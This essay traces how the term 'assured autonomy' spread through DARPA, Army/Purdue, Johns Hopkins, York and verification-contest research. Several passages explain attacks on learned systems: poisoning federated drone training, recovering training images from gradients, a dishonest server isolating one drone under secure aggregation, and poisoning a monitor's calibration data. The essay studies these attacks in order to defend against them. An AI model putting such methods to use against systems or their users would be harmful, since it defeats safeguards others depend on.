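The Army never included "assured autonomy" in the name of its programme. *US Army Artificial Intelligence Innovation Institute (A2I2) Aiding Multi-Domain Operations (MDO)* (Stanton, Cirincione and colleagues, 2020) describes a network of Army laboratories, computing facilities and outside partners. The network was meant to adapt AI to battlefields, where data are scarce and noisy and opponents try to deceive the software. The Army Research Laboratory agreed to give Purdue and Princeton up to $3.7 million over five years, starting in August 2020.

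Purdue University's *Research to bring more secure software for autonomous battlefield operations* (2020) announced the project without using the phrase "assured autonomy". The project team, led by Purdue's Saurabh Bagchi, planned a prototype called SCRAMBLE. It would include algorithms that tolerate manipulated data, explanations that help soldiers decide whether to trust a machine, and secure ways to spread computing across drones, vehicles and backpacks.

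By August 2021 Purdue University had a project page titled *Assured Autonomy Innovation Institute* (2021), which has "a2i2" in its address and lists the early publications. The new name fits the abbreviation better than the Army's, which has three words beginning with I. There seems to be no public explanation for the change. Purdue's researchers may have wanted a name for their own part of a much larger programme, or they may have found that "assured autonomy" described their work better than "artificial intelligence".

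### Poisoned data and leaked data

An attacker poisons a learning system by corrupting the data or the model it learns from. Poisoning is a particular danger in federated learning, in which several machines train a shared network without sharing their raw data. When drones train this way, each one learns from its own images and sends a server only its proposed changes to the network's weights. The server then combines the changes from all the drones.

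Suppose nine drones each propose changing a weight by 1, and a tenth, which an enemy controls, proposes −50. The average is −4.1, so one bad drone has reversed the change that the other nine proposed. If the server takes the median instead, the result is 1. But the median fails if the enemy controls six of the ten, and it tends to ignore uncompromised drones with unusual data, such as the only one that has flown in snow.

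The Purdue team studied attackers who control the server, the sensors or points in between, and who may work together. According to *Assured autonomy: What, from where, how, and what next?* (Bagchi, Narayanan and Kott, 2023), the team's defences use prior knowledge of how learning should proceed, or the usual relationship between a machine's data and its physical behaviour. For example, a drone that reports a sharp turn while its motors are running evenly would look suspicious.

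Federated learning is also less private than it seems. Consider one neuron in a network's first layer, which multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds them up and then adds a constant $b$. If the drone trains on a single image, and $g$ is the effect of the neuron's sum on the error $L$, then

$$\frac{\partial L/\partial w_i}{\partial L/\partial b}=\frac{g\,x_i}{g}=x_i$$

Anyone who sees the proposed changes to this neuron can recover the image, pixel by pixel, as long as $g$ is not zero. Recovery is harder with many images because their changes mix together.

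A common protection is secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the sum of all the drones' changes. Bagchi and colleagues reported that private data could still leak. A dishonest server could send all but one of the drones a network altered so that their changes to certain weights are zero. The sum for those weights is then the remaining drone's contribution alone. The team was developing a defence in which the drones compare the networks they receive. This should expose a server that sends them different networks, but probably not one that sends the same harmful network to all of them.

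Some of the project's work was closer to DARPA's. Early publications include a method for detecting which of a system's inputs have changed, related to Vanderbilt's monitors for unfamiliar images. The team also compressed networks to run on small devices and reported probabilistic guarantees on the networks' accuracy and speed. It is unclear whether the Army tested a complete SCRAMBLE prototype, or what followed the project's planned end in 2025.

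### "Not yet a commonly accepted definition"

Bagchi's two co-authors in 2023 were Priya Narayanan, who ran the Army Research Laboratory's autonomous systems division, and Alexander Kott, the laboratory's chief scientist. Almost six years after DARPA's programme began, the three wrote that assured autonomy was "rapidly gaining traction" in the Department of Defense but had no commonly accepted definition.

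They set out to define assured autonomy, but described only autonomous systems, as networks of sensors and computers that make decisions without people. They never said exactly what makes such a system assured, and came closest when they called for guarantees that hold despite failures and unknown attacks.

They also listed five foundations: machine learning that withstands manipulation, secure protocols for networks of computers, reinforcement learning, small networks for mobile devices, and control theory. The last would include Florida's proofs about learning controllers. The list does not include formal verification or assurance cases, two of the central methods in DARPA's programme. Yet that same year Wigness, at the same laboratory, helped write the survey that credited DARPA's programme with advances in formal verification, so even within one laboratory people were using "assured"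 for different bodies of research.

### Did the name still mean anything?

These projects arguably stretched the name until it meant very little. The Florida centre's results include work on epidemic models and on using sound to disrupt underwater data centres, and the Purdue project's publications include one on keeping information fresh in wireless networks. Someone told only that a project was about assured autonomy could not know whether to expect a proof, a privacy method or a smaller neural network. Neither project seems to have produced an assurance case that would help an official decide whether a vehicle was safe enough to use.

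Their defenders could answer that assurance without security is of little use on a battlefield. DARPA's methods depend on data that an enemy might corrupt. Vanderbilt's monitors compare new images with training and calibration data, so an attacker who adds pictures of a disguised vehicle to those data can make the disguise look familiar. The Collins Aerospace taxiing system normally gave priority to its GPS estimate, which an attacker could gradually distort, although the vision monitor might correct it while the centreline was visible. DARPA's programme did consider adversaries, since Vanderbilt's researchers tried to mislead a simulated car with painted lines. But the first-phase tests that DARPA described publicly dealt with obstacles and faults, and its platforms were single vehicles rather than groups that depend on one another's messages.

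The second argument is stronger as a defence of the research, because a safety claim that ignores a likely attack gives false confidence. It does less to justify the name, since "secure autonomy" would have described most of the Purdue work at least as well. The name fits the Florida proofs better, because they provide evidence, under stated conditions, about how a learning machine will behave.

The two kinds of work could also support each other. "Fewer than half of the drones are under enemy control" could serve as a condition in an assurance case, like the 30-knot limit in the DARPA ship example. Someone would still have to build a monitor for it, and counting compromised drones is much harder than measuring a ship's speed by radar.

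## The conference and the literature

Saurabh Bagchi of Purdue wrote in 2023 that assured autonomy had no commonly accepted definition. In 2020 he had served on the programme committee of a workshop on the subject, which grew into the International Conference on Assured Autonomy (ICAA). A regular conference can help turn scattered projects into a field by giving researchers a reason to read, review and cite one another's work. ICAA met in 2022, 2023 and 2024, but there is no public sign of a meeting in 2025 or 2026.

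### From workshop to conference

The Workshop on Assured Autonomous Systems, sponsored by the Johns Hopkins institute, took place online in May 2020 as part of a computer security symposium run by IEEE, a professional association for engineers. According to the workshop's web page, Neema, then still at DARPA, gave the keynote, and Karsai and Koutsoukos of Vanderbilt sat on the programme committee with Bagchi. Eight of the 15 papers had lead authors from Johns Hopkins or Vanderbilt. A notice on the online forum LessWrong, *Workshop on Assured Autonomous Systems* (2020), recommended the event to people interested in AI safety.

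DARPA's programme was thus well represented, but the organisers approached the subject from computer security. They asked mainly for ways to detect, respond to and recover from violations of safety, security and privacy. Formal verification appeared once in their list of topics, under security and privacy.

Lanier Watkins, a cybersecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, chaired both this workshop and the first ICAA, with the same three colleagues in the other leading posts. They reused most of the workshop's call for papers for the conference. ICAA's call shows that they had planned to hold it partly in Puerto Rico, but it took place entirely online.

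IEEE's proceedings of the three meetings list every paper with its authors' institutions (IEEE, 2022; IEEE, 2023; IEEE, *2024 International Conference on Assured Autonomy*, 2024). The counts below treat Johns Hopkins and its Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) as one institution.

| Meeting | Place | Papers | Papers with a Johns Hopkins or Vanderbilt author | Institutions | Papers with an author outside the US |
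|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Online | 16 | 12 | 11 | 2 |
| June 2023 | Johns Hopkins APL | 22 | 8 | 24 | 1 |
| October 2024 | Vanderbilt | 18 | 8 | 28 | 3 |

The conference drew in more institutions after its first year, but half of the 2024 papers were work-in-progress reports limited to four pages. Six of the nine full papers that year had an author from Johns Hopkins or Vanderbilt.

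About 115 authors came from outside the two universities that ran ICAA, and only six of them published at more than one of the three meetings. Koutsoukos seems to be the only author with a paper at all three. Some turnover is normal at a young conference, but a field needs people who build on each other's results from one year to the next, and ICAA had few of them from other institutions.

The papers' subjects were as varied as those of the Johns Hopkins institute's own projects. Some were close to DARPA's programme. In 2022 Ellis and colleagues presented their survey of where assurance techniques fit into an engineering project. In 2023 two researchers from the company Weather Gage Technologies described a watchdog that makes a self-steering ship obey the collision rules, much like Neema's sample platform. HRL contributed "Assured Point Cloud Perception", which probably grew out of its lidar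 work for DARPA. Researchers from Johns Hopkins presented a fallback controller for avoiding collisions. They included Schmidt and Kobilarov, two of the leaders of the VALUES project, so the controller may be a late result of that project. Other papers dealt with spam filters, the ethics of data breaches, and booby traps for satellites.

DARPA is not among the supporters named in the calls for papers. In 2022 the named supporters were the Johns Hopkins institute and IEEE's Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society. For 2023, Vanderbilt ISIS's *The 2nd International Conference on Assured Autonomy* names APL and says the organisers had applied for the society's support. By 2024 the society was only a "technical co-sponsor", according to Vanderbilt ISIS's *Call for Papers ICAA'24*, and the conference's name no longer included "IEEE".

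The agency helped in other ways. William Martin gave a keynote, probably in 2022, on his work at DARPA, which ICAA described as "at the intersection of Assurance and AI". Signe Redfield's keynote described a guide to verifying autonomous systems that she was helping to write for IEEE. The DARPA-funded Assured Autonomy Tools Portal advertised the first meeting in *2022 IEEE Conference on Assured Autonomy* and later advertised the third.

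The meetings were 15 and 16 months apart, so at the same pace a fourth would have taken place in early 2026. In June 2026 the newest call on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal was still the one for 2024. That alone is weak evidence that no fourth meeting took place, since nobody seems to maintain the page closely and it still contained long stretches of placeholder Latin. But searches for a later meeting also turn up nothing. Nobody appears to have announced the conference's end, so it may only be dormant.

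### What the 2024 call added

The 2022 and 2023 calls for papers were almost identical, with 13 and 12 suggested topics. The organisers rewrote the list for 2024 and expanded it to 26. According to ICAA, the new topics included alignment with human intentions, neuro-symbolic learning (which combines neural networks with explicit rules) and the evaluation of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots.

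The organisers also named runtime assurance for the first time, although authors had been writing about it from the start. Vanderbilt researchers had presented a safety check for learned controllers in 2022, and the ship watchdog and the fallback controller followed in 2023.

The other additions have different explanations. The chair of the 2024 programme committee came from Vanderbilt, which was already doing neuro-symbolic research for DARPA. Foundation models and alignment were by then popular throughout AI research, so any conference on safe AI would have had good reason to invite papers on them.

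A field can grow by taking on new subjects if its methods are useful there. One promising example is a 2023 paper that Neema co-wrote after returning to Vanderbilt, which uses formal methods to guide repeated prompts to a language model so that it hallucinates less. Suppose the model plans a drone's route and a checker finds that one leg crosses an airport. The checker can reject the plan, identify the rule that the leg broke, and prompt the model for another plan. As with runtime assurance, the safety argument then depends more on the checker and its rules than on the model.

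Other papers are harder to connect to the subject. One from 2024 describes using a language model to translate programs from C++ into Rust, a language that prevents certain memory errors. This may well make software safer, but it has little to do with autonomous machines. The conference had 18 papers that year, down from 22, and none mentioned alignment in its title. The 2024 call is therefore better evidence of what the organisers hoped to attract than of growth in the research.

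### A survey of the subject

Watkins and Christopher Rouff, the first conference's programme chair, also wrote the closest thing the subject has to a textbook. *Assured Autonomy Survey* (Rouff and Watkins, 2022) is a 116-page book in *Foundations and Trends in Privacy and Security*, a series of surveys and tutorials. Other titles in the series cover cloud security and mobile device hardware, so here too assured autonomy reached readers as part of computer security.

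Rouff and Watkins define autonomy as achieving goals with little or no human input, but they write that the meaning of assurance depends on who is using the word. To software engineers it means that a program meets its requirements, and to security specialists it means that information stays confidential, intact and available. They also cite a 2019 paper by Mueller, "The ABCs of Assured Autonomy", which proposed three foundations: perception that resembles a human's, less bias, and decisions that people can trace to their causes.

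They divide the subject into four main parts.

| Part | Topics | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | Safety, security, reliability | 17 |
| Governance, trust, ethics and privacy | One section on each | 13 |
| Assuring correct operation | Formal verification, model checking, testing, monitoring | 28 |
| Certification | Aircraft as an example, proposals, obstacles | 16 |

This is close to the range of the Computing Community Consortium's 2020 report, which Rouff and Watkins cite for the view that assurance is an interdisciplinary research area. The third part weights its topics differently from DARPA. Formal verification and model checking take up 18 of its 28 pages, while monitoring, which made up half of a DARPA technical area, takes up four.

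The survey's introduction doesn't mention DARPA's programme. Its references include a paper by Fremont on testing self-driving cars, but not the TaxiNet study, Katz and colleagues' proof, or the monitors and risk estimates from Vanderbilt. Some of this work was very recent when the survey was being written, but Cai and Koutsoukos had published their monitor in 2020, the year Koutsoukos served on the committee of Watkins's workshop. A newcomer could read the main survey of assured autonomy without learning about much of the best-developed research that DARPA funded under that name.

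It is unclear how often other researchers have cited the survey, but at least one paper seems to have used it. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, about a British workshop on inspection robots, describes a well-known scale of ten levels of automation in the same words as the survey. It takes its definition of assured autonomy, "understanding and mitigating risks of operating autonomous systems in our society", from the consortium's report. Vanderbilt ISIS's *ICAA 2024 hosted by VU-ISIS* defines it instead as the ability to ensure that such systems operate safely, securely and reliably. The first definition describes an activity and the second an ability, but neither requires the evidence that distinguishes assurance from confidence.

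### Other groups with the same name

In October 2022, seven months after the first ICAA, a separate group held another IEEE workshop on assured autonomy in Charlotte, North Carolina. Phil Laplante of Penn State chaired it, and no one from Johns Hopkins or Vanderbilt sat on its committee. ISSRE, the software reliability conference that hosted the workshop, called assured autonomy "a new term" on the workshop's page, although NASA had adopted it nine years earlier. According to IEEE, the organisers welcomed participants to the "First annual (we hope)" workshop, but it's unclear whether they held a second.

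This group came from software testing and brought its own methods. Rick Kuhn of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, one of the organisers, presented work with two colleagues on measuring how well a set of tests or training data covers the conditions in which a system is used. His two-page article *Challenges of Assured Autonomy* (Kuhn, 2024) later summarised this and related approaches.

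The method counts combinations of conditions. If engineers list $n$ conditions with $v$ possible values each, the number of ways to choose $t$ conditions and give each a value is

$$\binom{n}{t}v^t$$

If a scene has ten conditions, such as light, cloud and road surface, and each can take three values, there are 59,049 possible scenes but only 405 pairs of values. Fewer than 20 well-chosen scenes can contain every pair. But 20 scenes can contain at most 2,400 of the 3,240 combinations of three values, so a failure that occurs only with a particular combination of three values might still go undetected.

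TaxiNet's trouble with the aircraft's shadow came from such a pair of conditions, a clear sky and the time of day. Counting pairs would have revealed any gap in the training data for clear afternoons, even if nobody had thought about shadows. Counting covers only the conditions on the engineers' list, so it would have missed any they left out.

The name also spread in Europe. In autumn 2024, AISoLA, a conference in Crete on AI and software reliability, included a track called "Verification and Learning for Assured Autonomy". Its four organisers worked at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg, both in Sweden, and at the IT University of Copenhagen. In their introduction, *Verification and Learning for Assured Autonomy*, Pardo Jimenez, Dubhashi and colleagues (2025) wrote that learned components had opened a gap between what engineers build and what they can guarantee.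 They hoped to close it by bringing together specialists in formal methods, control and AI, the same kind of cooperation that DARPA had written into its contracts.

AISOLA's published programme had a narrower focus than ICAA's. Of its 16 contributions, five were about monitoring or runtime verification, which checks a system against a formal specification while it runs. Another three were about shields, which block unsafe actions by a learning system. One contribution was about monitoring underwater robots. ICAA had met in Nashville three weeks earlier, and none of its 18 titles mentioned monitoring, runtime assurance or shields.

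The European track therefore matched the technical content of DARPA's programme better than the American conference did that year. It also used DARPA's terms, such as "learning-enabled components". Those terms were already common in research on cyber-physical systems, though, and there is no evidence that DARPA paid for the track.

One of its organisers, Hazem Torfah of Chalmers, took the subject to a larger audience at RV 2026, an established conference on runtime verification whose keynote list includes his talk "Designing Assured AI-Based Autonomy". Assured autonomy was a theme of other keynotes there too. Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed Martin chose runtime assurance for learning-enabled autonomy, and a third speaker asked who watches AI agents.

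In May 2026, a workshop in Saint-Malo, France, had a related name, "Safe and Assured Autonomous Systems". According to ICDSAAS, participants studied how language models could turn people's speech, sketches and demonstrations into formal requirements.

### A small sample of papers

There seems to be no published count of how often "assured autonomy" appears in titles, abstracts or grants each year. A sample of 11 works can show how researchers have used the phrase and its close variants, but not how fast its use has grown. Two, by Belcastro and by Brat and colleagues, are from NASA's aviation research before 2017. Most of the other nine come from a few searches of preprints.

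In *Death by AI*, Falco (2020) applied the phrase to smart cities, where thousands of machines from different makers share the streets. Internet engineers traditionally follow the end-to-end principle, which leaves complex decisions to the devices and uses the network only to carry their messages. Falco argued that safety justifies a network design at the margins of this principle. He was at Stanford at the time and spoke at the 2020 workshop. By 2022 he was at Johns Hopkins, and he co-wrote two papers for each of the first two ICAA meetings.

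*Assured Learning-enabled Autonomy* (Mustafa, Mazouchi and colleagues, 2021) deals with reinforcement learning, in which a numerical reward guides the system. A fixed reward can become unsafe when conditions change, so the paper adds a second layer that predicts safety violations and adjusts the reward before they happen. On an icy road, for example, it might reduce the reward for keeping up speed. The learned controller keeps running with a changed objective, whereas a Simplex design would switch to a backup controller. To prevent a violation, the prediction has to be right and the controller has to respond to the new reward in time.

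*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) is the only paper in the sample known to acknowledge a contract under DARPA's programme. It is about measuring confidence in a learned component so that the result can be used in a dynamic assurance case.

The most recent papers move away from vehicles. *How Operations Research Powers and Orchestrates Generative AI Systems* (2025), whose full title begins with "Assured autonomy", is about AI agents in warehouses, clinics and finance. It treats assured autonomy as a property of the whole system that depends on limits on what the AI can generate, resistance to attack, and supervision during operation. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) proposes letting AI make control decisions in telephone networks while separate mechanisms check whether those decisions remain acceptable. This approach is very close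 to continual assurance, but the paper links it to "perpetual assurance", a term from research on software that adapts itself.

| Year | Work | Subject | Known tie to DARPA's programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Belcastro | Aviation safety | None (earlier) |
| 2016 | Brat and colleagues | Aviation safety | None (earlier) |
| 2020 | Falco | Smart cities | Spoke at the workshop where Neema gave the keynote |
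| 2021 | Mustafa and colleagues | Safe learning | None |
| 2022 | Ellis and colleagues | Survey of techniques | Discuss the programme |
| 2023 | *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* | Assurance cases | Funding |
| 2024 | Kuhn | Testing | None |
| 2025 | *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* | Inspection robots | None |
| 2025 | Abeywickrama and colleagues | Assurance cases and proofs | None |
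| 2025 | *How Operations Research Powers and Orchestrates Generative AI Systems* | Business operations | None |
| 2026 | *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* | Telephone networks | None |

Six of the nine later works, like DARPA's programme, are about showing that autonomous or learning machines are safe. The other three apply the phrase to cities, businesses and telephone networks. None of the works from 2024 onwards has a known tie to DARPA, which suggests that use of the phrase no longer depended on the agency's money.

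The sample is too small and uneven to support more than that. It is not random, and some authors may have had DARPA funding that is not counted here. Even in a random sample, one funded paper out of nine would be compatible with a true share from under 1% to 48%. Searching for the phrase also misses most of the work from the Florida centre.

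## The same problems under other names

The University of York, in England, started the Assuring Autonomy International Programme in January 2018, while DARPA was still choosing its contractors. York's programme also dealt with the safety of autonomous machines, but it had a slightly different name, British funding and its own method. Other researchers were meanwhile building communities around neural network verification and runtime assurance, mostly without a similar umbrella term. DARPA's phrase probably mattered little if these groups have done as well as the ones that used it.

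The York programme is an imperfect test because its name is so close to DARPA's, but it does show what happened to the same problem in another country under a different funder.

### York's programme

The University of York announced the programme in November 2017 (University of York, 2017). Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that gets part of its income from an engineering services company, promised £10 million over five years, and the university added £2 million. The total was worth about $16 million at the time, a little over a quarter of what DARPA budgeted for the first three years of its own programme.

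York intended other organisations to do much of the work. *Introduction to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme* (Kelly, 2018) lists the first five "demonstrators", real or prototype systems on which researchers would try out assurance methods. They included construction machines in Sweden, factory robots in Italy and a system for managing medication in a Derby hospital's intensive care unit. York included medicine from the start, whereas DARPA's platforms were all vehicles.

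The programme ended in 2023 after supporting 26 demonstrators and publishing 169 papers, according to the University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*. The foundation and the university then set up a successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, which opened in April 2024 as a £10 million partnership. The centre's news archive also records plans for a £35 million research building, announced in 2019, and a government-funded doctoral training centre in the subject. Rip and Voß look for this kind of infrastructure and renewed funding when they judge whether a term has stabilised. The Computing Community Consortium had asked for something similar in the United States in its report, without any visible result.

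### A safety case in six stages

York's main contribution on learned components is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a process that engineers follow while developing the component to produce a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. Its running example is a network that helps a self-driving car detect people at a pedestrian crossing.

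| Stage | What engineers do | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the car's safety requirements the component must meet | From 50 metres away, detect people on or near the crossing in their correct positions |
| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measurable properties of the network | Locate people to within 5 pixels and detect them with an accuracy of at least 0.93, in any pose and in the expected lighting |
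| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the images | Use the height of the car's own camera, and cover all times of day |
| 4. Learning | Train several networks, record the decisions and choose one | Collect more images if bright sunlight causes errors |
| 5. Verification | Test the chosen network independently, or prove things about it | Use difficult images that the developers have never seen |
| 6. Deployment | Test the network in the car and plan for its mistakes | Check that the car notices faulty images or outputs and responds safely |

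At the end of each stage, the engineers fill in a template for part of the argument and attach their evidence. The completed templates make up the safety case. If they find a problem at a later stage, they go back to an earlier one.

Hawkins and colleagues insist on keeping the verification images away from the developers. A developer who sees that the network misses a child in one of these images can retrain it until it finds that child. The network may still miss other children in similar light, but the test will no longer show this.

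The third stage is probably the hardest to complete. For a related task, recognising road signs, the guidance divides conditions into seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 392 combinations. Suppose that engineers want 95% confidence that the crossing network is at least 93% accurate in each of them. If it makes no mistakes, the number of test images $n$ per combination must satisfy

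$$0.93^n\le 0.05$$

so $n$ is 42, and the whole set needs 16,464 images. A network that makes a few mistakes needs more. Hawkins and colleagues accept that complete coverage is impossible for most practical systems, and ask engineers to record the gaps and explain why they are tolerable. An honest record of gaps is useful to a reviewer, but it relies on the engineers' judgement in just those conditions where they have no data.

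AMLAS also doesn't determine whether 93% is good enough. Engineers must first derive the acceptable level of risk from a safety analysis of the whole car. In 2022 York published SACE, a companion method for the whole system. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes it as eight stages that cover the machine, its surroundings and the people it encounters.

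Little of this requires new mathematics. DARPA paid mainly for tools, such as provers, monitors and software that recalculates an argument during a mission, while York wrote down a procedure that a safety engineer could follow with whatever tools were available. Hawkins and colleagues were wary of proofs that don't apply to the conditions in which a network is used. They noted that proving a network tolerates a change of less than 0.06 in each pixel does little to show how it copes with rain. York's procedure partly addresses Ellis and colleagues' complaint that DARPA's methods lacked a clear place in the wider engineering process. AMLAS's main limitation is that it was written chiefly for networks that finish learning before they enter service, so it is less useful for machines that keep learning.

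### Who uses it

A team from outside York tried the method on a complete example soon after it appeared. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system for pedestrians and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces.

Most of the evidence about companies and regulators comes from York itself. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *From Innovation to Assurance* (2025) describes a symposium that September with more than 100 participants and sessions on how industry and regulators were using the Centre's guidance. Speakers came from BAE Systems, the ship-certification company DNV, the energy regulator Ofgem and the Office for Nuclear Regulation. In January 2025 the Centre had also shown regulators its safety work on a robotic arm for dismantling nuclear sites. These contacts are closer than any on public record for DARPA's assurance cases, but speaking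 at a symposium does not show that a regulator has adopted the Centre's method. There seems to be no public count of the organisations that use AMLAS or of approvals that depended on it.

York had an advantage in Britain, where regulators already asked for safety cases. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the nuclear industry in 1965, eight years after the Windscale reactor fire. Offshore oil and the railways adopted it after accidents of their own. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator has to argue that the goal has been met. An engineer who adds a neural network to a British nuclear robot therefore already needs the kind of argument AMLAS produces.

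Habli and colleagues also concede that there is no robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that organisations adopt them largely because they seem sensible. Safety cases can turn into mere paperwork, as an official review found after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. So even wide use of AMLAS would not show that it makes machines safer. The same doubt applies to the assurance cases that DARPA's contractors built.

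### The BIG Argument

The Centre's most ambitious recent work extends the method to general-purpose AI. "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Habli and colleagues propose one overall safety case with four parts:

- an ethical argument, which weighs safety against values such as fairness and human autonomy
- an argument about the whole system, based on SACE
- an argument about any model trained for a single purpose, based on AMLAS
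- an argument about any general-purpose model, based on evaluations, outside audits and attempts to make the model misbehave

The parts are meant to constrain one another. One example is software that learns to recommend treatment for sepsis. Doctors worry that it will recommend a drug to raise blood pressure when the patient's is already high. The system argument has to include that hazard, and the model argument has to contain evidence that training penalised the recommendation. If either part changes, someone must check the other.

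Habli and colleagues aim this partly at the safety cases that AI developers and government institutes have begun to sketch for the most advanced models. Those cases usually concern whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, without reference to any particular use. Habli and colleagues object that a model does no harm by itself, because harm also requires a person with bad intentions and the means to act. They are right that context matters, but a developer who releases a model to millions of people can't describe every use in advance. Testing for abilities that would be dangerous in many settings seems a reasonable substitute until someone chooses a specific use, and the BIG Argument allows for it.

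In April 2025 the Centre for Assuring Autonomy announced funding from ARIA, a British government research agency, to study how such models could be used safely in self-driving cars (*2025 news*, 2025). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026), a York paper, returns to safety cases for advanced AI and cites both the Nimrod review and recent research on monitoring the written reasoning of AI models. In early 2026 the Centre also published work on why language models should explain their actions and on the difficulty of automating ship pilotage. It was still active in late October 2026.

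### Did York borrow from DARPA?

York's programme almost certainly arose separately from DARPA's. Kelly called it "a response to the review", meaning a review of robotics that Lloyd's Register Foundation had published in October 2016, ten months before Neema briefed bidders. The review identified assurance and regulation as a major obstacle. Neither the university's 2017 announcement nor Kelly's slides mention DARPA. York could have adapted the name from DARPA's programme, which had been public for almost three months when York announced its own, but nothing on record supports this.

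The two efforts shared ideas and people. The AMLAS guidance borrows a diagram of the aircraft taxiing system from *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, which Erfan Asaadi, Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai wrote under a DARPA Assured Autonomy contract. The influence in the other direction was greater. In 2015 Denney and Pai had written a paper with Ibrahim Habli, later one of the developers of AMLAS, that proposed "dynamic safety cases" which change along with the system. Denney and Pai credited this paper with motivating their DARPA research "to an appreciable degree". Dynamic assurance was the third technical area of Neema's programme, so Habli had helped to develop one of the programme's central ideas two years before it began.

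Their DARPA paper develops the idea by replacing part of the fixed argument with the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline. Software recalculates this probability as the aircraft moves, combining the camera image with the aircraft's recent positions and the network's recent estimates. If the chance of being outside the limit reaches 30%, the claim of safe taxiing no longer holds.

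In one simulated test, a network trained in clear weather steered the aircraft under an overcast sky. The network's own estimates revealed only 1% of the cases in which the aircraft was too far from the line, while the probability model detected 99%. The model also gave a false alarm in 20% of the cases in which the aircraft was within the limit, which would cause many needless stops.

### A contest for proofs

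Research on proving properties of neural networks has its own annual meeting and competition, and it began before DARPA's programme. Clark Barrett of Stanford and his colleagues published Reluplex, a program for such proofs, earlier in 2017. In September 2018, Lomuscio invited researchers to a symposium on the subject (*CFP*, 2018). He and Barrett opened it the following March, according to AAAI's *Verification of Neural Networks (VNN19)* (2019). The competition, VNN-COMP, grew out of that symposium and has taken place every year since 2020.

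Entrants write programs that must decide whether a network can break a stated rule. A toy example shows how many of them work. Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

$$h_1=\max(0,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,-x),\qquad y=h_1+h_2$$

The rule is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron can reach 1, so a program that bounds them separately can show only that $y$ is at most 2, and the proof fails. The program then splits the problem at $x=0$. The second neuron is zero when $x$ is positive, and the first is zero when $x$ is negative, so $y$ is at most 1 in both halves and the rule holds. A real network may have many thousands of neurons, each of which could double the number of cases. The best programs differ largely in how tightly they calculate the limits, because tighter limits mean fewer splits.

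*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists seven ranked programs and 25 sets of problems. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so guessing would raise a program's score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses were right. This rule is sensible for tools meant to provide certainty. α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, came first. Its developers reported that a new technique more than halved the time needed to prove that a network keeps a machine stable, which is a difficult task.

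One set of problems gives a rough idea of progress. It uses 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid each other, which Reluplex's developers had also studied. Some of their proof attempts took days and others never finished, while the 2025 contest allowed 116 seconds for each problem. But the contest's image transformers were still tiny, with at most 76,000 parameters, and classified only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

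The seventh VNN-COMP took place in Lisbon in July 2026, alongside the ninth International Symposium on AI Verification. A separate contest deals with networks that control moving systems. Sasaki and colleagues explain that tools in VNN-COMP work out what a network can output, while tools in their contest work out where the whole system could go over time. Four tools took part in their 2026 round.

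### Guards and grants

The aviation industry already had a standard for runtime assurance, ASTM F3269, when DARPA's contractors started work, and the programme built on it. Collins Aerospace cited it in its DARPA work. The standard dates from 2017 and originally covered drones, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft in general.

Researchers who check software while it runs have met at the Runtime Verification conference and its predecessor workshops since 2001, 16 years before DARPA announced its programme. Their basic methods do not depend on neural networks. Learned components are a newer interest, and two keynotes in 2026 were about them.

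The National Science Foundation started a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023, partly with money from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. It supported research on many of the same questions as DARPA's programme without using the name "assured autonomy". Both programmes used the term "learning-enabled", but it was common by then. It is unclear how much of the NSF programme continues in 2026.

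### Influence without the name

DARPA may still have helped these communities to form, and signs of this are most likely to be found in the verification contests. Neema and Barrett spoke on the same morning in May 2018, according to SoS-VO's *2018 Program Agenda* (2018), four months before the call for the first symposium. Barrett's university was a partner in Collins Aerospace's DARPA project. Taylor Johnson's group at Vanderbilt built the verification tool NNV with DARPA money. Johnson gave a paper with two colleagues at the first symposium, and VNN-COMP now lists him as one of its two general chairs.

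Some of the technical work also traces back to the DARPA programme. NNV came fifth in 2025. The sixth-placed program, from Stony Brook University, cites the same two papers for its method of describing sets of possible outputs, which Johnson's group had developed for neural networks during the programme. Feiyang Cai, who built Vanderbilt's monitors for unfamiliar images, later moved to Stony Brook and helped set one of the contest's problems, in which one network generates pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance and another estimates that distance, much as in Vanderbilt's braking experiment.

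These links show that DARPA's money supported people and methods that the community still relies on, but not that the community needed DARPA. The four programs that beat NNV calculate their limits in other ways, and the aircraft-avoidance problems are older than the programme. The contest's taxiing problem uses Katz and colleagues' network, which had other funders. CPS-VO's *Program Co-Chairs* names DARPA as one of at least eight sponsors of Johnson's research. Proofs about neural networks were becoming an active subject anyway, and DARPA most likely made the subject grow faster and kept it more focused on vehicles.

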